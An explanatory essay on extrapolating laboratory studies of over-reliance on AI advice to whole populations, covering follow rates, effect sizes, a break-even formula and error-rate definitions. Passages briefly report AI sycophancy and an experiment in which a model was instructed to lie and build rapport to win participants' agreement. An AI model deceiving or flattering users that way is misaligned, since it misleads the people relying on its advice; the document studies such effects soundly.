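# Extrapolating laboratory findings on AI over-reliance to whole populations

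## What the experiments measure and what the claims about society say

Over-reliance on AI means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, or relying on the system more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers study it mostly in short experiments in which volunteers answer questions with an AI's help, and count how often the volunteers accept a wrong answer. According to Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, people in the Wharton "cognitive surrender" experiments accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time.

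People soon turn numbers like this into statements about everyone. In July 2026 an Agence France-Presse story in the South China Morning Post, *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026), cited recent studies as a sign that heavy reliance on AI puts memory, decision-making and critical thinking at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more guarded. It notes that AI systems can make medicine and science easier to understand, but warns that their errors, and their tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can impair informed decisions. Both texts concern population-level epistemic effects, meaning changes in how accurate, varied or well founded a whole society's beliefs are. Short experiments do not observe such changes. Whether their results can be extrapolated to a society depends on what the experimenters measured and which claim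 about society the results are used to support.

### The advice-taking experiment

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard design to studies of human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice. In the AI version, the participant reads a question with a known right answer, gives an answer, sees what the AI recommends and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of this kind. Twenty used the two-step sequence. Four, often as one part of a larger set of experiments, showed the advice together with the question, so there was no first answer to compare with the final one. Designs also differ in whether the advice appears automatically or only when the participant asks for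 it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested both, and in both cases people with access to AI almost stopped admitting that they did not know.

A participant's first answer, given before seeing the AI's advice, matters because agreement with the AI does not show that the AI changed anything. Suppose the advice is wrong, and one participant gives up the right answer to follow it while another already held the same wrong answer and keeps it. The advice harmed only the participant who switched, but both cases count as over-reliance under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which ten of their 22 studies applied. The traditional count therefore overstates the damage AI does, because it includes errors that people would have made anyway. Another ten studies used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues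 introduced in 2023. Relative self-reliance measures how often people who start out right keep their answer despite wrong advice, and relative AI reliance measures how often people who start out wrong switch to right advice.

Two other measures are common. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people change their first answer to the AI's. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 0.3.

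These measures suit questions with one right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the measures work poorly for conversations with a language model, because a user may accept one part of a reply and reject another, or adopt its framing but not its conclusion. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, with an average of about 309 per study. Seven studies used a simulated AI instead of a working one.

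### Terms and units

Four rates describe what happens when people can consult an AI. The consultation rate is the share of questions on which they ask it. The follow rate is the share of those questions on which they adopt its answer, and the AI error rate is the share of those questions that it answers wrongly. Alternative accuracy is how often people would be right without the AI, using whatever they would otherwise use, such as a search engine, a colleague or memory. In the laboratory, the experimenter fixes several of these rates. For example, if the advice appears on every screen, the consultation rate is 100%, regardless of what participants would have done at home.

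The follow rate is meaningful only as two numbers, one for right advice and one for wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, rejecting right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. These figures alone don't show whether participants were too suspicious of the AI or how well they told right advice from wrong, because they are shares of all trials. Calculating follow rates requires dividing each share by the number of trials with that kind of advice. If the AI had been wrong in 20% of trials, participants would have followed 74% of right advice and about 52% of wrong advice, which would show a fair ability to tell the two apart. If it had been wrong in 30%, the rates would have been 70% and 68%, and participants could hardly have told right advice from wrong.

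Studies usually report effects on accuracy in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that accuracy in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues was 27% without AI and 9% with it, and that the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%. The drop in accuracy is 18 percentage points, or two thirds of the starting level, and the headline's "three times" expresses the same drop as a ratio. All three figures are correct, but they give very different impressions. The headline also omits that the researchers engineered the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. The study therefore compares wrong advice with no advice and does not measure how AI advice in general affects accuracy.

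Other studies report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average, and dividing an effect by it allows comparison between outcomes on different scales. A shift of 10 points on a 100-point attitude scale is 0.4 standard deviations if people's attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points. The same effect can give different results depending on what the researcher scores. For single answers marked right or wrong, with 27% right, the standard deviation is √(0.27 × 0.73), or about 0.44, so a fall of 18 percentage points is 0.41 standard deviations. If the researcher instead scores each person's total on a whole quiz, and the totals have a standard deviation of 15 points, the same fall is 1.2 standard deviations. A figure in standard deviations therefore needs to be converted back into right and wrong answers before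 it can be applied to a population.

### Four claims about society

Warnings about AI and public knowledge tend to combine several claims. *Doom Researching* (2026), a conceptual paper on repetitive AI-assisted searching, argues that effects on individual users "aggregate into a societal-level epistemological risk". Individual effects can aggregate into at least four different outcomes, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

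The simplest claim is that average accuracy falls: people hold more false beliefs than they would without AI. A one-session experiment can address this directly, since it can compare the accuracy of people with and without the system. What it yields is the effect on its own questions, at its own AI error rate, against its own alternative. (Many experiments leave participants nothing to consult but their memory, which is not how most people settle a question that matters to them.)

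Another claim is that reliance on AI correlates people's errors, meaning that they tend to be wrong on the same questions. People who are each right 80% of the time can correct one another if they are wrong on different questions, but not if they all take their answers from one source that is also right 80% of the time. Experiments can test part of this claim. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice made people's choices converge, even though sycophancy, the slanting of advice toward what the user already thinks, pulls them apart. The convergence seems to be partly because the advice carried information, and people who learn the same facts should agree more, so it doesn't prove that their errors are shared. An experiment in which everyone consults one system also can't show how much the sources that a real population uses overlap. For ideas, as opposed to factual answers,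 *Doom Researching* cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies by de Rooij and Biskjaer, which found a small but statistically significant homogenizing effect.

People may also lose the ability to judge unaided. This is a claim about change within a person over months or years, so a single session cannot test it. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that most studies in his field measure accuracy and reliance immediately after exposure, so they cannot show whether an effect persists. He adds that even repeated measurement of reliance would miss a loss of unaided ability, because a person can use a good system well while becoming less able to manage without it. An unaided test at the end of a session would detect an immediate after-effect. Researchers would have to follow people over time to detect what Mitchell, Agarwal and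 colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call longitudinal effects, which grow or only appear as use continues.

The last claim is that society produces less new knowledge. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains the mechanism with the example of investing. An investor needs general knowledge of shares, bonds and the economy, as well as knowledge of their own circumstances, such as income and tolerance for risk. People usually acquire both together, and their learning adds to the general knowledge available to others. An AI that supplies a good tailored answer removes a reason to learn, so it may also remove that contribution. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), general knowledge can eventually vanish while personal advice remains excellent. Participants in a laboratory session have no shared body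 of knowledge to add to, so the session can at most measure one part of the mechanism, which is how much less effort people make once advice is available.

These effects can run in opposite directions. An AI that is right more often than the sources it replaces will raise average accuracy, but that accuracy also gives people reason to consult it on everything. As a result, more people share its remaining errors, and they get less practice in working things out. A finding that AI users answer more questions correctly would count against the claim about average accuracy but not against the other three.

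### Three readings of the evidence

Ibrahim and colleagues treat the laboratory results as an early warning. They argue that following an incorrect AI diagnosis today is the start of a process that erodes a doctor's diagnostic skill, and that communities that adopt similar AI advice drift toward similar decisions. They answer the objection that documented harms are few and often isolated by arguing that valid methods for measuring over-reliance in conversation with language models don't yet exist, so a lack of evidence is not a sign of safety. They add that it would be a mistake to wait for proof when harms develop as slowly as the loss of skill. They also don't expect better systems to remove the problem, because the errors of a more capable AI are harder to notice.

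*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives reasons why evidence of gradual harm may be missing even if the harm is real. A dangerous answer can be copied and inspected, but a gradual shift in someone's confidence or reliance may leave no comparable trace. Cause is also hard to establish. If a person grows isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be causing the isolation, or the isolation may be leading them to use it. These are good reasons to measure the effects and take precautions, but they do not show how large the harm is, because the evidence could be missing whether the harm is large or very small.

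Other researchers expect the effects to shrink in ordinary use. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the laboratory findings on persuasion, including a British study with more than 42,000 participants in which conversations with language models moved political attitudes by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. But he notes that researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign must first get their attention, which he considers the hard part. *Don't panic yet*, which Simon wrote with Sacha Altay in 2025, reports that more than 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. The two also cite research showing that people habitually favor their own beliefs over what others tell them, and so fail to use good information more often than they accept bad information.

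Several later works agree. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that fears about AI and public opinion will prove exaggerated. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that AI systems in one study moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, yet no effect is visible outside such studies. A field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), is consistent with this.

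Most of this evidence is about persuasion, whereas over-reliance is about advice. A persuader has to reach people who did not ask and who often have settled opinions. Someone who asks an AI a question is already paying attention and may have no opinion to defend; in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues, people without AI answered "I don't know" 44% of the time. Simon's bottleneck largely disappears in that situation. People still tend to discount advice, and the many rejections of correct advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* are consistent with this. The expectation that effects will shrink is therefore well supported for political attitudes, but much less so for factual questions that people choose to ask an AI.

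A third group, mostly economists and modelers, holds that the effect on the individual is the wrong quantity to study. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) distinguishes its analysis of aggregate dynamics from work on "individual or local effects". In its model, people pass on distorted information and developers train the next AI on the result. If that loop is strong enough, small errors grow, even though nobody is malicious or irrational. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a social dilemma in which each person benefits from using AI, but widespread use degrades the material from which future systems learn. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) focuses on how broadly a single system pools beliefs. Several local or specialized systems keep an error in one subject from spreading to others, while one global system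 links the subjects.

If these writers are right, a small laboratory effect doesn't rule out serious harm to society, and a large one may do little damage where feedback is weak and sources are many. People who never consult an AI are affected too. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks researchers to account for this ambient exposure, especially when they compare outcomes before and after mass deployment. The weakness of this position is that its models assume the values of their central quantities, the strength of the feedback and the breadth of the pooling. The models show that collective harm is possible without large individual harm, but estimating its likelihood requires measurements that advice-taking experiments do not provide.

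The early warning and the expectation of shrinking effects imply different sizes for the same effect, so field evidence could decide between them. Testing the argument about feedback would instead require data on whole networks of people and systems.

### From a laboratory number to a population claim

Claims about average accuracy require the first five steps below, and claims about shared errors or the production of knowledge also require the sixth.

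1. Read the laboratory number: what the participants did, compared with what, and in which unit.
2. Replace the rates that the experimenter set, above all the AI error rate, with those of ordinary use.
3. Adjust for the people, tasks and AI systems that the experiment did not include.
4. Allow for change over time, as people learn when to trust the system, form habits or lose skills.
5. Check the result against field experiments.
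6. Combine individuals into a collective, taking account of errors they share and of what they pass on to one another and to later AI systems.

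## Reading a laboratory result correctly

The 80% figure and the "three times less accurate" headline come from two different 2026 studies. One study gave people an AI that was wrong about half the time, and the other gave them an AI that was wrong almost every time. Both report several effect sizes, most of which do not measure the effect of having an AI.

### An AI that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in all. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but people tend to think it costs 10.

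Participants could consult or ignore a working chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, shown next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the trials, chosen at random, where a trial is one person answering one puzzle. On the other trials, it gave the tempting wrong answer with a short, confident explanation.

Study 1 tested 359 people in a university laboratory. A third of them had no chatbot and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The others solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the trials. In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it.

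| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The 80% that Constantin reported is at the top of this range. Across all the experiments, participants followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they received. The gap between the two columns shows how well participants distinguished right advice from wrong. It was 13 points in Study 1 and about 35 points with payment and feedback, but under time pressure participants did not distinguish the two at all.

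### What each figure compares

The follow rate covers only the trials on which people asked the chatbot. In Study 1, participants asked on 52.8% of the trials where the chatbot was wrong, and followed it on 79.8% of the trials where they asked, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of all the trials where it was wrong. The 80% figure also can't be applied to people who did not ask, because participants who trusted AI more both consulted it more often and followed more of its wrong answers.

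Even 42% overstates how many errors the chatbot caused. Shaw and Nave did not record participants' first answers, so their count includes people who would have made the same mistake anyway. Many probably would have, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the one people tend to reach unaided.

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, averaged over trials with and without a consultation. If the chatbot had no effect on people who left it closed, the whole fall comes from the 52.8% of trials on which they opened it, and accuracy on those trials fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. So out of every 100 consultations that produced a wrong answer, participants followed about 80, but without the chatbot they would have got only about 27 of these right and the other 53 or so wrong anyway. This estimate is rough, but its assumption seems reasonable, since the people in Study 2 who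 used the chatbot once or never did about as well as people without one.

The paper's main effect size is a Cohen's h of 0.81, which researchers conventionally call large. Cohen's h measures the distance between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ is accuracy with right advice and p₂ is accuracy with wrong advice. The 0.81 therefore shows how much the quality of the advice matters, and says nothing about whether people do better with the chatbot or without it. The same formula gives much smaller values for the comparisons with no AI:

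| Comparison in Study 1 | Accuracy | Difference in points | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice against wrong advice | 71.0% and 31.5% | 39.5 | 0.81 |
| Right advice against no AI | 71.0% and 45.8% | 25.2 | 0.52 |
| Wrong advice against no AI | 31.5% and 45.8% | −14.3 | −0.29 |
| Access to the AI, wrong half the time, against no AI | 51.25% and 45.8% | 5.45 | 0.11 |

The last row gives the effect of access at the experiment's own AI error rate. With equal numbers of right and wrong trials, average accuracy was (71.0 + 31.5) / 2, or 51.25%, compared with 46% for people without the chatbot. Access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore raised average accuracy by about 5 points. The gain is plausible because the chatbot was slightly more accurate than people working without it, and participants followed its right answers more often than its wrong ones. The paper's standard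 errors imply a margin of about 4 points either way for this gain, and a wider one after accounting for each person answering seven puzzles. The gain would shrink as the AI error rate rose and disappear at the break-even error rate.

Odds ratios can also be confusing. Shaw and Nave report that participants in Study 1 had about 14 times lower odds of answering correctly with wrong advice than with right advice. Odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Participants answered correctly 71.0% of the time with right advice and 31.5% with wrong advice, a ratio of 2.3. The raw odds were 2.4 and 0.46, which differ by a factor of about 5. The reported figure is higher still because it comes from a statistical model that estimates the odds for a given person on a given puzzle, which usually gives larger ratios than an average over everyone. The percentages are the figures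 to use for a population.

The result on payment and feedback also needs a baseline. In Study 3, they raised the rejection of wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. This is not clear evidence of less over-reliance, because accuracy also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%, on the one puzzle that each participant tried without the chatbot. People who try harder solve more puzzles themselves, so they more often have a right answer to set against the chatbot's. Compared with accuracy on that puzzle in the same condition, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18.7 points with payment and feedback and by 11.7 points without. Access to the chatbot raised average accuracy by about 7 points without payment and feedback and lowered it by 1 point with them.

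Each person did only one puzzle unaided, so these differences have margins of error of around 7 points. That is too imprecise to establish that payment made wrong advice more harmful, but the results do show that a higher rejection rate need not mean a larger benefit from AI. Because payment and feedback came together, it is unclear whether people became more careful or learned during the session that the chatbot made mistakes.

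In Study 1, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Their accuracy was also about 5 points higher, so a little under half of the extra confidence matched a real improvement. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 26 points with the chatbot and 20 without it.

### An AI that is almost always wrong

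When an AI is usually right, over-reliance on it is hard to distinguish from good judgment. Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this problem by making the advice bad. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that texts on the internet seldom mention, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, did so almost every time. The first experiment used the live model, and the other four showed participants its recorded answers.

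Studies 2 to 4 also tested whether money makes people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". These are the results of Study 3, which reminded participants of the payment before every question:

| Condition in Study 3 | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
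| AI, no payment | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| No AI, payment | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% |
| AI, payment | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% |

Without payment, accuracy fell by 17 points but wrong answers rose by 47. The other 30 points came from people who would have said "I don't know" and now gave a wrong answer. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because it counts "I don't know" and a wrong answer the same way. The share of wrong answers, in the last column, is therefore a better measure than accuracy for anyone concerned with how many false beliefs people hold.

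Payment helped somewhat. Participants asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 points in each of the three experiments that used payment. The team had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but it found no such interaction in any of the three. Still, at the rates in the table, the average participant would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, while answering "I don't know" to all six would cost nothing.

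Only Study 2 measured confidence. Among unpaid participants, it rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with AI, about two and a half times as high. The "twice as confident" in Constantin's headline fits the paid participants better, whose confidence rose from 37.7 to 73.5. Unpaid participants without AI were well calibrated on average, with an accuracy of 28%, but those with AI had an accuracy of 10%.

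That very large error partly reflects what people reasonably expect of an AI. A confidence of 76 would be about right for advice that is correct three quarters of the time. In July 2026 the team asked newer models the same six questions. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right by the team's own answer key, so someone who copied either model's answers would have scored 83%.

The accuracy of people with AI is also a weaker measure of their remaining knowledge than it seems, because the answer key accepts a few of the recorded answers. One of the three answers about the turtle is "green", which counts as correct. One of the three about a football team's uniform is white with blue trim, and the key accepts "white". A participant who copied every answer would therefore score between 6% and 11%, depending on how strictly the coders treated the uniform. Unpaid participants with AI scored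 between 7% and 10.5%, so they appear to have copied almost everything and given up nearly all the answers they could have found alone.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people will abandon correct answers for fluent wrong ones, at least on film trivia. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much if the advice were usually right.

### What reviews of many experiments find

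A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Because most researchers do not make the AI wrong on purpose, it gives a better idea of how people perform with AI systems as they are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

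Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find and read the studies. The update covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review, and the pattern is the same. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

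A claim about average accuracy requires comparing people who have AI with people who don't, because that shows what access to AI does for people. Comparing people who have AI with the best performer available, whether human or AI, shows how far the combination falls short, and this shortfall is easy to misread as evidence that AI makes people worse.

The gap between people's score with an AI and the AI's own score is not a clean measure of over-reliance. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI accuracy of 73% for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. They still fell 4 points short of the AI, so they lost more by overriding right advice than they gained by overriding wrong advice. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with equally accurate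 advice, which was better than either they or the AI did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

In both meta-analyses, AI helped people more on tasks where the AI alone outperformed people alone. The film questions were an extreme case of the opposite, because participants could answer 28% of them and the AI almost none. This difference explains most of the apparent conflict between the harm in the film study and the average gain in the meta-analyses.

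However, the average gain doesn't transfer directly to a population. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 93% of the variation among their results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor predictor of the gain from any particular use. Their outcomes also include speed and creative quality, which don't directly measure whether people's beliefs are true.

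### What else can distort a laboratory number

The choice of questions can reverse the sign of a result. Researchers who study over-reliance need cases in which the AI is wrong, so when a system makes few mistakes, they have to select or create them. This is legitimate as long as readers treat the result as a measure of how often people follow wrong advice, not as the effect of AI. The kind of mistake also matters. Shaw and Nave's chatbot always gave the error that people find most tempting, which probably raised the follow rate, whereas a strange mistake may make people suspicious. The 2024 reviewers warn more generally of bias in the choice of research topics, because the tasks and set-ups in published experiments may not resemble practical uses of AI.

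Experiments also differ in what the AI is instructed to do. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers told the model that its only goal was to get the participant to choose its answer. They allowed it to lie and asked it to build rapport. The result can show how well a dishonest adviser persuades people, but an ordinary assistant's errors are accidental, and it usually makes no sustained effort to defend them. Some experiments only simulate an AI, and the 2026 meta-analysis excludes these.

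A subtler problem is that an experiment can combine a real product's reputation with an artificial error rate. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw explains that he and Nave told participants they had access to ChatGPT, and that participants didn't know about the manipulation. People therefore brought whatever trust they had gained from using the real product. Nave adds that it makes sense to defer to an AI when it is right, "and many times it is". The 80% follow rate thus reflects how people treat a system they expect to be good, even though the experiment made the AI wrong 50% of the time. It would be a mistake to assume that both rates would persist together in a population, because people would have many chances to notice that half of the answers were wrong.

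Many participants are crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. Marcoccia and colleagues paid a base rate of £0.30. Such low pay gives people a reason to finish quickly, which they can do by copying the AI. The evidence on whether this matters is mixed. The 2024 review found no significant difference between types of participants, but the 2026 update found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other people did. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the contrast between right and wrong advice was about as large in Study 1, run mainly in a laboratory, as in Study 3, run entirely online (h of 0.83 and 0.78). Studies of crowd workers may therefore understate the benefits of good advice more than they exaggerate the influence of bad advice, although the two findings come from different tasks.

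Participants may also do what they believe the experimenter wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. They may see a chatbot placed beside every question as an invitation to use it. In Study 2 of the film experiments, unpaid participants asked for advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. A 10-cent payment for accuracy gave participants a reason to ignore any such invitation, but it reduced the average only to 4.9. A wish to please the experimenter is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, though such a small payment is a weak test.

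Measuring behavior can change it. In Study 2, participants had to rate their confidence after each question, and those without AI or payment said "I don't know" only 17% of the time. In Study 3, which didn't ask for ratings, the figure was 32%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing. With AI, the share was close to zero in both studies, so the measured effect of AI depends heavily on how often people say "I don't know" without it. Across the five experiments, that effect ranged from 16 to 41 percentage points. The press reported the largest, a fall from 44% to 3%.

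If journals and researchers prefer striking results, small experiments are published mainly when chance has made their effects large, which can distort the literature as a whole. Vaccaro and colleagues found that smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI, so the average gain of 0.53 may be somewhat too high, although they detected no missing studies with a standard method. They found no significant sign of this pattern when the comparison was with the better of human or AI alone. Neither test covers how often people follow wrong advice. There, a harmful result is the more striking one, so selective publication could exaggerate the harm.

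Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data, limits this problem within a study. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three of their experiments, and Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered four of their five. But preregistration does not affect which result a news story picks out. An extrapolation should therefore start from the results for all conditions, including the accuracy of people without AI, rather than from the single figure in a headline.

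## Replacing the experiment's error rate with real ones

An estimate for ordinary use should keep what Shaw and Nave's experiments showed about people, mainly how often they follow right and wrong advice. It should replace the values the experimenters chose, especially the 50% AI error rate. The calculation needs a short formula and real-world figures for three of its terms.

### The average effect of access

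Let e be the AI error rate, a the consultation rate and b alternative accuracy. F is the follow rate for right answers and W the follow rate for wrong ones. Asking the AI changes whether a person ends up right in only two cases:

- The AI is right, the person would have been wrong, and the person follows it. This happens in a share (1−e)F(1−b) of consultations and adds a right answer.
- The AI is wrong, the person would have been right, and the person follows it. This happens in a share eWb of consultations and removes a right answer.

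In all other cases, the person is as right or wrong as before. Subtracting the losses from the gains and multiplying by the consultation rate gives the average effect of access:

change in accuracy = a[(1−e)F(1−b) − eWb]

The break-even error rate is the value of e at which this is zero:

e* = F(1−b) / [F(1−b) + Wb]

The break-even point doesn't depend on the consultation rate. A bad estimate of how often people ask therefore makes the estimated effect too large or too small, but it can't turn a gain into a loss. The sign of the effect depends on the other four quantities.

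If people follow right and wrong advice equally often, at a rate f, the formula simplifies to a × f × (AI accuracy − alternative accuracy). Heavy reliance then helps when the AI is more accurate than the alternative and harms when it is less accurate. People who can tell right advice from wrong do better than this, because their F is larger than their W.

The formula counts "I don't know" together with wrong answers, so it must be changed before it can describe false beliefs. With equal follow rates, false beliefs increase whenever the AI's error rate exceeds the share of people who would have answered wrongly without it. In the film-trivia study by Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid participants without AI gave right answers 27.8% of the time and wrong answers 40.5% of the time. If everyone copied an AI that was wrong on half of those questions, right answers would rise from 27.8% to 50%,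 but wrong answers would also rise, from 40.5% to 50%.

### The formula and the experiment compared

In Study 1, Shaw and Nave found an F of 92.7%, a W of 79.8% and an unaided accuracy of 45.8%. The formula then gives a break-even of 0.502 / (0.502 + 0.365), or about 58%.

The observed accuracies, 71.0% with right advice and 31.5% with wrong advice, give a different figure. At an AI error rate of e, average accuracy would be 71.0 − 39.5e percent, which equals 45.8% when e is 25.2 / 39.5, or about 64%.

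The gap arises because the formula uses one follow rate for everybody, but people override wrong advice more often when they know the answer. Wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy by about 27 points per consultation. If those who asked would otherwise have been right 45.8% of the time, they followed wrong advice on about 59% of the questions they would have answered correctly and about 97% of those they would have got wrong. The overall follow rate of 79.8% is the weighted average of the two. By the same calculation, people who would otherwise have been wrong followed right advice about 85% of the time.

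With 85% for F and 59% for W, the formula gives 63%. The last percentage point arises because participants opened the chatbot slightly more often when it was right. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds of following wrong advice, which supports the explanation. The gap is still within the experiment's margin of error, since varying unaided accuracy across its 95% confidence interval moves the observed break-even from 55% to 72%.

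The calculation should therefore use how often people who would have been wrong on their own follow right advice, and how often people who would have been right on their own follow wrong advice. Experiments that record participants' answers before showing them the advice measure both. Relative AI reliance is the first rate, and relative self-reliance is 100% minus the second. Studies that report only overall follow rates tend to make the break-even look lower than it is.

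### What people would have done otherwise

People in Study 1 who had only their own reasoning were right 45.8% of the time. Suppose they could have searched the web instead and found the right answer 90% of the time. At the overall follow rates, the break-even would then fall to 0.093 / (0.093 + 0.718), or about 11%.

| Alternative accuracy | Break-even, overall follow rates (93% and 80%) | Break-even, corrected follow rates (85% and 59%) |
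|---|---|---|
| 45.8% | 58% | 63% |
| 70% | 33% | 38% |
| 90% | 11% | 14% |
| 95% | 6% | 7% |

An AI that is wrong 20% of the time would help people who would otherwise have answered a hard puzzle from memory, and harm people who would otherwise have found a reliable page. Whether access to AI raises or lowers accuracy depends on what it replaces, and few over-reliance experiments measure that.

Experiments that compare chatbots with search engines come closer to real error rates. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reviews several. In one by Kaiser and colleagues, people used either Google or ChatGPT to choose the best of several options. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and did no worse. Liang and colleagues gave people 24 tasks with Bing's chatbot and Bing's search engine and found no difference in performance, although people felt more successful with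 the chatbot. In these studies, the AI saved effort, but its average effect on accuracy was close to zero.

A search engine isn't always a good alternative, however. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, people who searched online to check a false or misleading news article became 18–22% more likely to rate it as true. The 90% assumed in the example above may be reasonable for looking up a train timetable but far too high for checking a contested news story.

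Outside experiments, people can check an AI's answer against other sources, but many experiments prevent this. Yazan and colleagues let 199 participants browse freely while using a chatbot that answered three of six questions correctly, and recorded the pages they visited. Some participants checked regardless of the question and others never did, so over-reliance persisted. Consulting another AI predicted higher accuracy, but an ordinary web search did not. A follow rate for use at home should come from experiments like this one, because it then accounts for the errors people catch by checking.

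Most search engines now show an AI-generated summary, often above the results, so a comparison between a chatbot and a search engine may be between two AI products. Such a comparison can show the effect of adding another chatbot, but a claim about AI as a whole requires knowing how accurate people are when they use sources without AI, which is getting harder to measure.

### How often the AI is wrong

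Published error figures differ mainly in their denominators. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks AI models difficult factual questions and publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. Its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This is not the share of all questions the model gets wrong, though it is easy to misread that way. The same article ranks the model second for the share of questions answered correctly.

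Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the test, gives the definition:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate's denominator leaves out questions the model answered correctly. If a model got 65% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 59%, it would give wrong answers to 59% of the remaining 35%, or about 21% of all questions.

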